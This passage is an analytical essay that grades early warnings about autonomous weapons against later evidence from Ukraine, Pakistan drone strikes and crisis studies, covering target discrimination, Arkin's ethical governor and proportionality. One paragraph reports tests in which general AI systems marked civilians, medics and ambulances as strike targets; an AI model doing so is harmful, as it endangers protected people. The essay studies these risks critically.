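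In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe wrote in September 2026 that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones "has not yet arrived", but she thought one with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years. Zelensky warned the United Nations that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, according to NPR.

CSIS also found that Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and that Ukrainian sources often call any unmanned system "autonomous". Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon must select its own target, so a drone that locks on to a car its pilot picked does not qualify. It does qualify under a looser definition that Sparrow mentioned, which covers weapons that can act "independently of immediate human control". But the Javelin missile already met the looser definition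 before 2007, so the fact that newer weapons meet it is weak evidence that the warnings were right.

The strict reading below uses the Pentagon's definition and counts only weapons that search for people, vehicles or buildings, which excludes the Harpy. The loose reading also counts terminal guidance. Sparrow wrote specifically about letting weapons choose their targets, so terminal guidance isn't evidence that he was right on either reading.

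| Claim | Reading | What | When | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey: robots will decide whom, where and when to kill | Strict | 0.5 | No mark | 0.5 |
| | Loose | 1 | No mark | 0.5 |
| Sparrow: human approval will hold in the short to medium term | Either | 1 | 1 | No mark |
| Sparrow: armies will then let machines choose targets | Either | 0.5 | No mark | 1 |
| Adams: people will no longer be able to direct their weapons | Strict | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
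| | Loose | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of the claims included a quantity, so they aren't marked on how much. The half marks for what happened are based on reports about the V2U, the Molniya and the drones over Kyiv, which make it likely that a few kinds of weapon now choose some of their targets. A reader who doesn't accept Ukrainian officials' word for that would change those marks to "cannot yet be tested". Independent proof that such drones routinely choose targets would raise them to 1.

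Sharkey gets half marks for cause because armies did want cheap weapons that needed fewer people, but the change did not come from the American programmes that alarmed him. Adams loses marks for timing on the strict reading because he was writing about systems under development in 2001, and people still direct most attacks a quarter of a century later. Sparrow's forecast that human approval would last for a while was the least dramatic of the four and the only one to get full marks on the strict reading.

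## Telling a soldier from a civilian

To be lawful, an autonomous weapon must aim only at legitimate targets. Sharkey thought this ability was decades away, if it was possible at all, but Arkin expected robots eventually to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot would have to recognise objects such as tanks and human beings, judge whether a person is a fighter, a civilian or someone wounded or surrendering, and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Software has become good at recognising objects, but there is very little evidence that it can make either judgement.

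### Fifty years and a barnyard cow

The 50-year figure comes from a talk in London in August 2009. Hartley's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots* paraphrased Sharkey as saying that a killer robot's ability to tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away. Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) quoted Sharkey as saying that robots "do not have the necessary discriminatory ability", but gave no number of years. The US Air Force had just published its plan to 2047, in which it expected advances in AI to let machines "make combat decisions and act within legal and policy constraints".

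Sharkey's articles differed on how long robots would be unable to tell civilians from combatants. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) compared the robots of the next 25 years to the BLU-108, an American submunition. It releases four warheads that search the ground for hot objects of a certain height and fire at them. If dropped on a town, they would destroy buses, cars and lorries. He wrote that, at best, a robot would likewise be able to sense a target but not tell an innocent person from a combatant.

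Three years later, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) allowed that machines might achieve limited visual discrimination in "narrowly constrained circumstances" within fifty years, though he suspected that no computer would ever match a human's. "Within fifty years" is nearly the opposite of "at least 50 years", so Hartley may have compressed a longer answer. The 2012 article is too late to be graded as a 2000s warning, but it shows that Sharkey thought common sense, not eyesight, was the hardest part.

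The barnyard example is also a journalist's wording. Scientific American wrote in 2008 that computers could not make simple visual discriminations "such as picking a cow out of a barnyard scene", just before a sentence it credited to Sharkey. This was a description of computers in 2008, not a forecast, so it gets no grade. It was roughly fair, since programs did badly at finding cows in photographs in the PASCAL challenge, a standard research contest of the time.

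### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's proposal was the "ethical governor", a program that stands between a robot's decision to attack and its weapons and can block the attack. He named it after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. By 2009 Arkin and two colleagues had a prototype working in a simulator. It put each proposed attack through four tests:

1. **Is the identification certain enough?** Perception software gives every possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty, λ. The attack can go ahead only if λ reaches a threshold, τ, that people set before the mission.
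2. **Does any prohibition apply?** Some prohibitions come from the law of war, and changing them requires permission from two people. Others come from the orders for that mission. A single one is enough to block the attack.
3. **Does any rule require the attack?** At least one must, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged." Without such a rule, the robot holds its fire.
4. **Is there a way to attack that keeps the harm acceptable?** The program tries each weapon from each release point and estimates the deaths and damage. It then consults a table that shows how much unintended harm to allow for a target of a given importance, on a scale from 1 to 5.

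If an attack fails a test, the robot carries on with its mission and reports the reason.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The program found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. That much harm was within the table's limits, so the attack could proceed.

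Sharkey had given insurgents burying their dead as an example of people it would be inappropriate to attack. Arkin's governor blocked an attack on the mourners only because of where they stood. None of the rules his team published for the demonstration would have protected the same men at a grave in an open field.

The design also depended on other software to supply the certainty figure in the first test. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. Sharkey objected that the governor itself could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. Arkin seems to have given this problem more weight over time. The conclusions of his 2007 report, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted (Schneier, in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*), listed four "daunting problems" but did not include recognising combatants. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in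 Unmanned Systems*, Arkin repeated the list almost word for word and added recognising combatants to it.

No army is known to have put the governor in a weapon. Arkin later told Robohub, a robotics website, that his laboratory was using a version of it for health care.

### Recognising objects

Deep learning made computers much better at recognising objects after 2012. Programmers had previously tried to specify which features a program should look for. A deep neural network instead adjusts millions of numbers as it processes labelled photographs, until its answers match the labels. In autumn 2012 such a network won ImageNet, a contest in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Its error rate was about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. By 2015 the best error rate was below 4 percent, slightly lower than a trained person's on the same test.

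One of Sharkey's main arguments was that a computer needs a precise definition to work from, and that nobody could write one for "civilian". Neural networks undermined this argument by learning to find cows from examples, without a definition of "cow". Sharkey had allowed in his 2012 article that a "black swan event" might change his mind, and the first ImageNet result came a few months later.

Weapons with this ability were in wide use within about 17 years of his London talk. According to a defence source quoted by Janes (2026), Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months of 2026, and most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. But the number of launches doesn't show how often the software picked the right object. Nor do the hit rates that Ukrainian officials and manufacturers gave CSIS, because a drone can hit the lorry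 it aimed at even when that lorry is the wrong target.

According to the same interviews, harsh weather can make sensors malfunction, and the software has trouble tracking fast or camouflaged vehicles. Manufacturers also have to keep retraining it on new footage as the enemy changes how its equipment looks. Developers and soldiers quoted in Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* call the new weapons brittle and often less precise than a skilled pilot.

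Decoys are a harder test than ordinary vehicles. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said its software could tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). The ministry gave no error rate. Russian crews have started painting vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse the software, so they presumably think it works fairly well but can be fooled. There seems to be no independent public error rate for any of these systems, and nearly all the favourable evidence comes from their makers or users.

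In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine vision still could not distinguish targets independently. An attack a year later suggests that some now can. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone approached a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Investigators concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it chose its exact target, probably propane tanks, by itself (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

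The case is stronger than the earlier reports about Russian drones because it rests on more than one official's word. The investigators found no antenna through which a pilot could have steered the drone. They also read its unencrypted code, which they said showed what kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers inside two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the computers' model. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the published photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials.

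If the officials are right, better recognition would not have made anyone at the petrol station safer, because people had chosen the station as the target and none of the officials described any check for bystanders.

### Judging people

Two people can look alike to a camera but have different rights under the law of war. A man with a rifle may be a soldier or a shepherd, and a man lying in a field may be wounded or taking aim. One of Sharkey's examples in 2009 was children whom fighters force to carry empty rifles. Deep learning can pick up differences that nobody knows how to define, but only if they show in the image and someone has labelled the training examples correctly. Sharkey's conclusion about civilians may therefore still be right, even though his argument about definitions was wrong.

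Sharkey expected the problem to be worst against insurgents. He thought that in a conventional war with clearly marked uniforms, robots might raise much the same problems as ordinary bombardment. The war in Ukraine is mostly of that kind, but uniforms have not solved the problem. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian developer said that software might fail to tell the two armies apart because their soldiers may be wearing the same uniform. An interviewee told GZERO Media that software had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, and the people who noticed the error took it as a reason to keep a human in the loop.

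Ukrainian developers have reportedly trained software on videos of Russian troops to recognise their uniforms and behaviour. Forces News relays a warning that if those troops put on civilian clothes, the software might learn to ignore clothing and look for suspicious behaviour instead. It would then endanger anyone who moved like a soldier, including a civilian running for cover.

An army can avoid having to tell soldiers from civilians by presuming that everyone in an area is an enemy. In June 2026 Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, said that in a one-off test about two years earlier, ten drones in a "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar without human oversight. He said the drones had no connection to an operator and that "Everything it sees will be killed" (Tom's Hardware (2026)). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones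 Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed.

The SGR-A1 sentry gun relied on the same presumption in the Korean border zone. The presumption may not endanger civilians if none are left in the area, but it doesn't protect a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, described a similar shortcut for buildings to Gwara Media. Operators can show a Russian drone what a warehouse looks like, send it in a certain direction and have it attack the first one it finds, whether that warehouse holds shells or flour.

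More capable AI has not removed the difficulty. The American company Vals AI found that leading AI systems marked civilians, medical workers and ambulances as targets for a strike, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). In one comparison, 14 systems received the same AI-generated picture with two prompts, one that described a realistic scene with medics and wounded people and one that presented the picture as coming from a computer game. Leading systems are good at identifying what is in a photograph, so failure to recognize the people and vehicles is unlikely to be the main explanation. But these are general-purpose systems, not drone software, and a single artificial picture can't establish a battlefield error rate.

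People also misjudge who is a civilian. Sharkey retold the journalist Seymour Hersh's account of a 2002 strike in Afghanistan, in which CIA drone operators mistook a man for Osama bin Laden and killed three people. The three were reportedly locals collecting scrap metal.

### Why 95 percent accuracy is not enough

Most people in a town are not fighters, so even a small error rate can produce a long list of wrong targets. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, and its software is right 95 percent of the time about fighters and about civilians. It correctly flags 95 fighters. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 civilians, or 495 people:

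Share of flagged people who are civilians = 495 / (495 + 95) ≈ 84 percent

The example assumes that one person in a hundred is a fighter, that the software makes mistakes equally often about both groups, and that it judges each person once from appearance alone. It also assumes that the software is 95 percent accurate in the field. If half the people in view were fighters instead, as might happen near a trench, only 5 percent of those flagged would be civilians. To get the same result in the town, the software would have to mistake no more than one civilian in 2,000 for a fighter.

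A second check would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. Two such checks, each 95 percent accurate, would reduce the civilian share to about 22 percent. But a second look through the same camera would probably repeat many of the same mistakes, because a spade that looks like a rifle in one frame will look like one in the next.

The example also shows a weakness in the first test of Arkin's governor. Software trained on equal numbers of fighters and civilians would report about 95 percent certainty for a typical person it flagged, but only 16 percent of the people it flagged in the town would be fighters. With the threshold at 90 percent, the governor would accept hundreds of civilians as combatants. Because the law protects people whose status is in doubt, the software would have to adjust its certainty for how rare fighters are in each place.

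For the same reason, outperforming soldiers may be harder than some writers expected. In *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) argued that robots needed only to break the law less often than people do. They wrote that this "appears to be a low standard", but they thought it an important one. They cited the same Army survey of troops in Iraq as Arkin, but its question about mistreating noncombatants covered hitting or kicking someone and needlessly damaging property, at any time during a deployment. Most soldiers pass thousands of civilians without shooting at any of them. A robot that wrongly attacked one civilian in twenty would be far more dangerous than the troops in the survey.

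The figures look much better if software can only call off attacks. When a person has already chosen a target, a program that recognises civilians 95 percent of the time would prevent most mistaken strikes, and its false alarms would make the army miss some opportunities but cause no deaths. Some experts Kramer mentions go further and argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, since an ordinary shell or unguided bomb cannot react to what it is about to hit. This is the best case for something like Arkin's governor, but no public figures from combat show how well it would work.

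### Weighing lives against military gain

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and the aim that will do the least harm. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". If there were 200 children in a school near a target, he wrote, such software might find a bomb that killed only 50 of them. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all.

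Arkin's program searched for the least harmful way to attack, but it left people the hard problem of rating the target's importance, which is most of the judgement. In the convoy simulation, people had already rated the target's importance at 2 out of 5 and filled in the table that allowed a little harm to civilians at that level. Arkin's team acknowledged that these values were hypothetical. On a real battlefield, a convoy could become much more important within a day if the enemy needed its ammunition for an assault, so somebody would have to keep updating the rating.

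Sharkey added that the value of a target has to be discounted by the chance that it isn't there, because an informant may be lying or someone further along the chain may have passed on a mistake. He called the full calculation impossible but noted that commanders have to make such decisions almost daily. They rely on a subjective estimate, so a machine could do as well as a commander without finding the one correct answer.

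That also makes the ability very hard to test, because a decision about proportionality, unlike a photograph of a tank, has no correct label to check the software against. Researchers could compare the software's decisions with those of a panel of experienced officers and military lawyers, but disagreements within the panel would limit what the comparison could prove. No army has published such a test of a weapon in use, and the reports from Ukraine concern finding and hitting targets, not deciding whether the harm is worth it.

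### Grading Sharkey and Arkin

Neither forecast included a quantity, so neither gets a mark for how much.

| Forecast | Part of the task | What | When | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey: at least 50 years away | Recognising objects | No mark | 0 | 0 |
| | Judging a person's status | No mark | Cannot yet be tested | Cannot yet be tested |
| | Weighing proportionality | No mark | No mark | Cannot yet be tested |
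| Arkin: robots will eventually do better than soldiers | Recognising objects | 0.5 | No mark | 0.5 |
| | Judging a person's status | Cannot yet be tested | No mark | Cannot yet be tested |
| | Weighing proportionality | Cannot yet be tested | No mark | Cannot yet be tested |

Sharkey's claim was about timing, so it isn't scored on what would happen. "Friend from foe" did not cover proportionality. The zeros apply only if the phrase included recognising military equipment, and his 2012 article gives some support for the narrower reading that he meant only whether people are soldiers or civilians. On either reading, the forecast about people's status can't be confirmed before 2059. It could be proved wrong sooner, but nothing reported so far from Ukraine comes close to disproving it.

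The 50-year figure proved a poor forecast for perception because Sharkey was judging future progress by the methods he knew. He told Times Higher Education that he had worked in artificial intelligence for 30 years and that "we can't do this type of thing". His experience was good evidence of what machines could do in 2009, but much weaker evidence of what they would do once researchers had far more labelled pictures, faster chips and a method that needed no written definitions. Those advances help less with judging a person's status, because the facts that decide it are often missing from the picture.

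Arkin was partly right about recognition, because software can now spot some vehicles before a human operator does, though only in favourable conditions. Most of the improvement came from software that interprets images from fairly ordinary cameras, whereas he had expected much of it to come from better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls.

Arkin's main forecast remains untested because nobody has compared how robots and soldiers behave in similar places with similar numbers of civilians. Such a comparison would have to count the civilians that robots and soldiers correctly left alone as well as those they killed. The result would also depend on who programmed the robots. Arkin was probably right that a machine will not shoot a prisoner out of anger or revenge, but the drone in Zaporizhzhia did harm without either motive.

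## Whether distance makes killing and war easier

People still aim most armed drones, and governments decide where to send them. Critics in the 2000s predicted that remote operators would kill more readily, that governments would use force more readily, and that unmanned weapons would make accidental wars more likely.

Sparrow (2009), in *Predators or Plowshares?*, made all of these claims. His opening paragraph describes a future in which distance has "greatly reduced" the psychological barriers to killing, but later in the article he says only that distance "may" make it easier to decide to kill. He concluded that worries about "remote control killing" could not justify arms control by themselves, because states tolerate shelling a coast from a battleship and bombing a whole area from a B-52, which also involve little contact with the people attacked. He thought the risk of more wars, including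 accidental ones, was a much better reason for a treaty.

In 2010 Philip Alston, an Australian law professor who was then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful executions, warned that killings ordered far from the battlefield could lead to a "Playstation" mentality, according to Reuters' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010). He wanted the CIA to stop its drone strikes and leave any justified ones to regular forces with proper oversight. The phrase stuck, but his remark about operators was a reasonable worry and not a research finding, since his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010) mainly examined the law on targeted killing.

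### 14 al-Qaeda leaders and 687 civilians

Alston was writing about the CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan. In an article on Sharkey's August 2009 talk, Hartley cited casualty figures from the same campaign as evidence that military robots had not reduced harm to bystanders. Between January 2006 and April 2009, 60 drone attacks had supposedly killed 14 members of al-Qaeda and 687 civilians.

According to Carlyle (2009), in *Drones "kill 687 Pakistani civilians"*, the figure of 687 civilian deaths came from The News, a Pakistani newspaper, which credited it to "the Pakistani authorities". Two days after the newspaper published it, Cole (2009), in *Pakistan*, put the 687 "Innocents" in the headline of a blog post. The numbers are odd, because if the 60 strikes killed only 14 wanted leaders and 687 civilians, they killed no ordinary Taliban fighters.

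Later counts let us check this. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London organisation, collected press reports, official statements, court papers and its own field research on each strike, and gave a low and a high figure for the dead. The Bureau's first row below adds up its entries for the same dates from *The Bush Years* and its list for 2009, *Pakistan*. The leaked record is an internal document by Pakistani officials, which the Bureau published in *Leaked Pakistani report confirms high civilian death toll in CIA drone strikes* (2013). New America's count comes from Bergen and Rowland's *New view of drone death toll* (2013).

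| Count | Period | Civilians killed | All killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The News | January 2006 to 8 April 2009 | 687 | 701 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism, strike by strike | The same | 188 to 373 | About 500 to 750 |
| Leaked Pakistani record | 2006 to 24 October 2009 | At least 147 | 746 |
| New America | 2006 to 24 October 2009 | Up to 207, plus up to 198 unidentified people | Not given |

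The figure Sharkey used was therefore about two to four times too high. It is especially hard to reconcile with New America's count, which covers six more months of strikes and would include only 405 civilians even if every unidentified person was one.

The newspaper or its sources probably counted everyone except the wanted leaders as a civilian. Its total of 701 deaths fits the Bureau's range for all the dead. Carlyle also repeats monthly figures for 2009, which total 152 deaths by early April. The Bureau recorded 116 to 190 deaths for those months, of which only 28 to 53 were civilians.

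The lower counts have problems too. The leaked record names none of the dead and lists almost no civilian deaths for 2009, although the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found credible reports of them in at least 17 strikes that year. The Bureau's *US officials attack far from authoritative leaked drone report* (2013) puts the record's higher figure for civilian deaths at 220 and reports that unnamed American officials dismissed the record as "far from authoritative". The Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA's Predator Drone Campaign* disputed the 687 figure and counted only 68 people who were clearly civilians among 1,372 killed by June 2010. That count relied on press reports, which often repeated officials' descriptions of the dead as militants.

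American officials were further from the truth than Sharkey. In June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said there had not been "a single collateral death", which Bergen and Rowland call improbable. Other officials admitted to about 50 civilian deaths since 2001. The Bureau counts at least 80 in one strike on a religious school in October 2006. Local officials recorded the dead as 80 children and one man, and The News printed the names and ages of 69 children. Pakistan's president at the time, Pervez Musharraf, maintained that the dead were all militants in training.

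The corrected figures still mean that an average strike in this period killed between three and six civilians. They can't show that distance made operators careless, because the toll later fell while the operators stayed just as far away. Bergen and Rowland estimated that civilians were 2 percent of those killed in 2012. Kelly's *More Than 2,400 Killed in Obama's Drone Wars* reports that a 2013 strike on another religious school destroyed one or two rooms and killed between six and nine people, although as many as 80 students were asleep in the building.

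Orders and intelligence explain that change better than psychology does. Around 2007 the head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre proposed "signature strikes", in which crews attacked unidentified people because of how they behaved. The White House agreed. That decision made it easier to kill the wrong people, regardless of how the crews in Nevada felt about their work.

### The people at the controls

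Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone crew members for a 2014 paper in the Journal of Anxiety Disorders. They found that 4.3 percent had symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 percent of troops returning from deployment. In 2013 the military health researchers Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier deployments, they found that mental health problems were about equally common in both groups.

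Drone pilots were no less troubled than pilots who flew over the battlefield, which suggests that killing through a screen didn't feel like a video game. One reason may be that a drone crew often sees more. A bomber crew drops its bombs and leaves, but a Predator crew might watch a man for days, kill him and then keep the camera on the spot while his relatives collect the body.

But neither study measured how readily anyone fired. A person can be eager during an attack and distressed about it a month later. Long hours and changing shifts also wear crews down, so some of their strain may have little to do with killing. And pilots who report symptoms may lose permission to fly, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

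An incident in February 2010 fits Alston's warning much better. A Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for hours in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. The crew played down signs that children were present and told troops on the ground that the passengers seemed to be fighters. Helicopter crews then attacked, killing between 15 and 23 civilians. The Army's investigation blamed, among other things, "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" by the Predator crew. The helicopter crews were close to the scene, but they relied on what people at a distance had told them.

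The most direct comparison between drones and crewed aircraft comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst who advised the US military on civilian casualties. In 2013 he found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. He used classified data on about a year of air strikes, which nobody outside the government can check. His finding counts against the common official claim that drones were safer for civilians, but it does not show that distance was the cause. The two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions, and Lewis himself emphasised the drone crews' lack of training in avoiding civilian casualties.

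### Kherson

Better evidence of remote operators who kill readily comes from the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Russian forces on the opposite bank of the Dnipro river fly small drones across it in attacks that residents call a "human safari". In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that these drones had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the city since the previous July. It had interviewed residents and examined hundreds of videos, many of them posted online by Russian units or their supporters. In October it reported a total of more than 200 dead over a wider area.

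The victims included people walking, cycling and waiting for buses, and the drones struck ambulances too. Live cameras showed the operators whom they were attacking. The commission concluded that the attacks were deliberate and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Some of the videos came with threats telling residents to leave the city.

These attacks look more like Alston's "Playstation" mentality than anything in the American studies does, but the screen doesn't explain all of it. The commission found that the attacks followed a coordinated policy meant to spread terror and drive people out, so the operators were doing what their commanders wanted. Russian infantry had also shot civilians at close range in Bucha in 2022. Ukrainian pilots across the same river use similar screens, and the commission did not find a comparable campaign on their side.

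The physical distance was also much shorter than Alston had in mind. A Predator pilot in Nevada was thousands of miles from danger and went home after work. A drone pilot near Kherson is usually within range of enemy drones and artillery, and has had years of war to learn to hate the other side. Both can recognise a civilian on camera, which gives a conscientious operator a chance to stop but also helps one who wants to kill civilians to aim.

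No public study has compared remote operators with nearby soldiers who had the same orders, training and view of the target. Researchers would need that comparison to isolate the effect of distance.

### Are governments readier to use force?

Asaro's "How Just Could a Robot War Be?" (2008) raised the worry that robots would make wars easier to start. Sparrow connected this worry to American politics, where many officials believed that voters would not accept heavy losses abroad. He argued that robots could make war politically easier by "promoting the illusion that war can be fought without casualties". The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, went further in *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019), arguing that the most advanced systems "might essentially remove all political risk" and so make attacks substantially more likely.

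James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested part of this in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), a study for the US Army War College. They gave Americans descriptions of possible military operations and randomly varied which forces would carry them out. People were more willing to support drone strikes than ground operations, but drones had little advantage over piloted aircraft. Because the versions were assigned at random, the type of force must have caused the differences in support. However, the respondents were ordinary citizens answering a questionnaire about an imaginary operation. A president has to consider advisers, allies and an election, and may not follow the polls anyway.

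The small difference between drones and piloted aircraft makes sense because, against an enemy with weak air defences, a piloted jet already offers most of the political safety that Sparrow associated with robots. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, and piloted aircraft dropped nearly all the bombs.

The campaign in Pakistan is better evidence that drones lowered the threshold for using force in practice. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism lists about a dozen strikes there from 2004 to 2007, 38 in 2008 and, counting its second list, 54 in 2009. Kelly reports that covert campaigns in several countries included more than 390 strikes in Obama's first five years, eight times the total under George W. Bush. The United States was not officially at war with any of those countries, and many American voters paid little attention.

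In September 2008, American commandos crossed the Afghan border and raided a Pakistani village, where local officials recorded 18 deaths. Pakistan protested so strongly that the United States is not known to have sent another such raid in the rest of that year, but its drones carried out more than two dozen further strikes in the same period. Without drones as an alternative to ground raids, the United States would probably have attacked much less often.

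American casualties were only part of the reason. Drones also made attacks easier to deny. Pakistan's government had secretly agreed to early strikes on condition that the CIA never acknowledged them. Its army sometimes claimed the strikes as its own, and Musharraf reportedly told a CIA officer that "In Pakistan, things fall out of the sky all the time." A captured pilot would have disproved such claims. FPRI adds that American law sets different transparency rules for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and both have flown armed drones. This evidence agrees with Sparrow's separate warning that robots would help governments avoid public scrutiny.

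The Pakistani case involves real decisions, but nobody can know what would have happened in 2008 without drones. The argument also fits raids and isolated strikes better than full-scale wars. No government is known to have started a major war because it expected robots to do most of the fighting.

The question is still open after more than a decade of such research. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a RAND dissertation published in July 2026, accepts that unmanned weapons might affect leaders' readiness to use lethal force but finds that "the impact remains unclear". It offers a framework for thinking about such decisions, which may help researchers design better tests but can't substitute for testing.

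### Why Ukraine doesn't settle it

The war in Ukraine, where drones cause most of the casualties, has shown that having many drones does not spare an army heavy losses. Even the drone pilots are only partly out of danger, because each side hunts the other's pilots. When both armies have the same cheap weapon, the advantage that worried Sparrow mostly disappears.

This doesn't refute him, because he had called war without casualties an illusion and argued that leaders might believe in it before the fighting started. We can learn little about that from Ukraine. Russia invaded in February 2022 with well over 100,000 soldiers and few armed drones. Its leaders seem to have expected a quick victory because they underestimated Ukrainian resistance, not because they thought machines would take the losses.

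A fair test would need a government that had a large drone force, faced an opponent without one, and was undecided about going to war. The US drone campaign in Pakistan comes fairly close for small attacks. Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting for years by the time they had millions of drones between them, so their war isn't such a test.

### Accidental war

Sparrow expected accidents for several reasons. Long-range drones could wait just outside another country's borders, leaving its leaders little time to decide whether an attack had begun. Patrols by rival drones would bring opposing forces into contact more often in peacetime. If the machines could also open fire on their own, a bad decision by software might start a war.

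The best-known test of how states react to losing a drone came on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. Iran said it was in Iranian airspace, and the United States said it was over international waters. President Trump approved air strikes, then cancelled them shortly before they were due, saying that about 150 people might have died, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a crewed American patrol plane nearby but chose not to.

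The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg has argued that this restraint is typical. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he had people with military and national security experience play through similar crises that differed only in whether the aircraft they lost had a crew. Players who lost a drone tended to retaliate less forcefully. With no dead or captured pilot, leaders face less pressure for revenge. Drones may also calm a crisis by showing what the other side is doing.

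Wargames let researchers watch experienced people argue over a decision, which surveys cannot do. But each group of players makes only one decision, so these studies have few results to compare, and the players face no real consequences. The consequences were real in the Iranian case, but there is no similar case to compare it with. Trump also had other reasons to avoid a war, and a different president might have gone ahead with the strike.

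Lin-Greenberg's result concerns what happens after a drone is lost, and Sparrow's argument is mostly about how the confrontation begins, so both can be right. A government that expects a mild reaction may send drones to places where it would never send a pilot, and its opponent may shoot at them more freely. Nobody has good estimates of how much either rate changes, but if incidents became five times as frequent and each were half as likely to escalate, the overall danger would be two and a half times as great.

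Some confrontations have grown from drone flights, but in two of them the largest response followed the loss of something people valued more than a drone. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria and bombed the base that controlled it. Syrian air defences then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel responded with a much larger wave of strikes. By January 2024, militias backed by Iran had attacked American troops in Iraq and Syria more than 150 times in about three months, mostly with drones and rockets, and the United States had answered with limited strikes. After a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan that month, the United States hit more than 85 targets.

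Other encounters have not led to fighting. A Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper over the Black Sea in March 2023, and the drone crashed. About twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations. Sparrow was right that drones would multiply such encounters, but governments have so far contained them.

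A human missile crew made the deadliest mistake of this kind. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, and Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq. A few hours later an Iranian air defence crew, expecting retaliation, mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Sparrow's point about short decision times was sound, but it applies to fast missiles as much as to robots.

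None of these incidents led to an accidental war, and no known war has started because software opened fire by mistake. This doesn't prove Sparrow wrong, because even if drones had raised the chance of an accidental war from 1 percent a decade to 3 percent, sixteen years without one would still be the most likely result.

### Grading the claims

None of the three predictions had a date, so their timing is not graded. On the strict reading, they are correct only if distance itself makes operators kill more readily, governments are readier to start full-scale wars, and the risk of accidental war has risen. On the lenient reading, it is enough that some operators treat killing lightly, and that there are more attacks inside other countries and more dangerous encounters in peacetime. The 687 figure described the past, so it is graded only as a statistic.

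| Claim | Reading | What | How much | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty strikes killed 14 al-Qaeda members and 687 civilians | Either | 0.5 | 0 | No mark |
| Remote operators kill more readily | Strict | Cannot yet be tested | No mark | Cannot yet be tested |
| | Lenient | 1 | No mark | Cannot yet be tested |
| Governments become readier to use force | Strict | Cannot yet be tested | Cannot yet be tested | Cannot yet be tested |
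| | Lenient | 1 | Cannot yet be tested | 0.5 |
| Accidental war becomes more likely | Strict | Cannot yet be tested | No mark | Cannot yet be tested |
| | Lenient | 1 | No mark | 1 |

The 687 figure gets half marks for what happened because the strikes killed many civilians but also many fighters, whom the figure leaves out. The warning about readiness to use force has a mark for quantity because Sparrow wrote that governments might be "much more willing" to go to war, and no study has measured by how much. It gets half a mark for cause because secrecy mattered in Pakistan, as well as the safety of American troops.

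## Whether anyone can be held responsible

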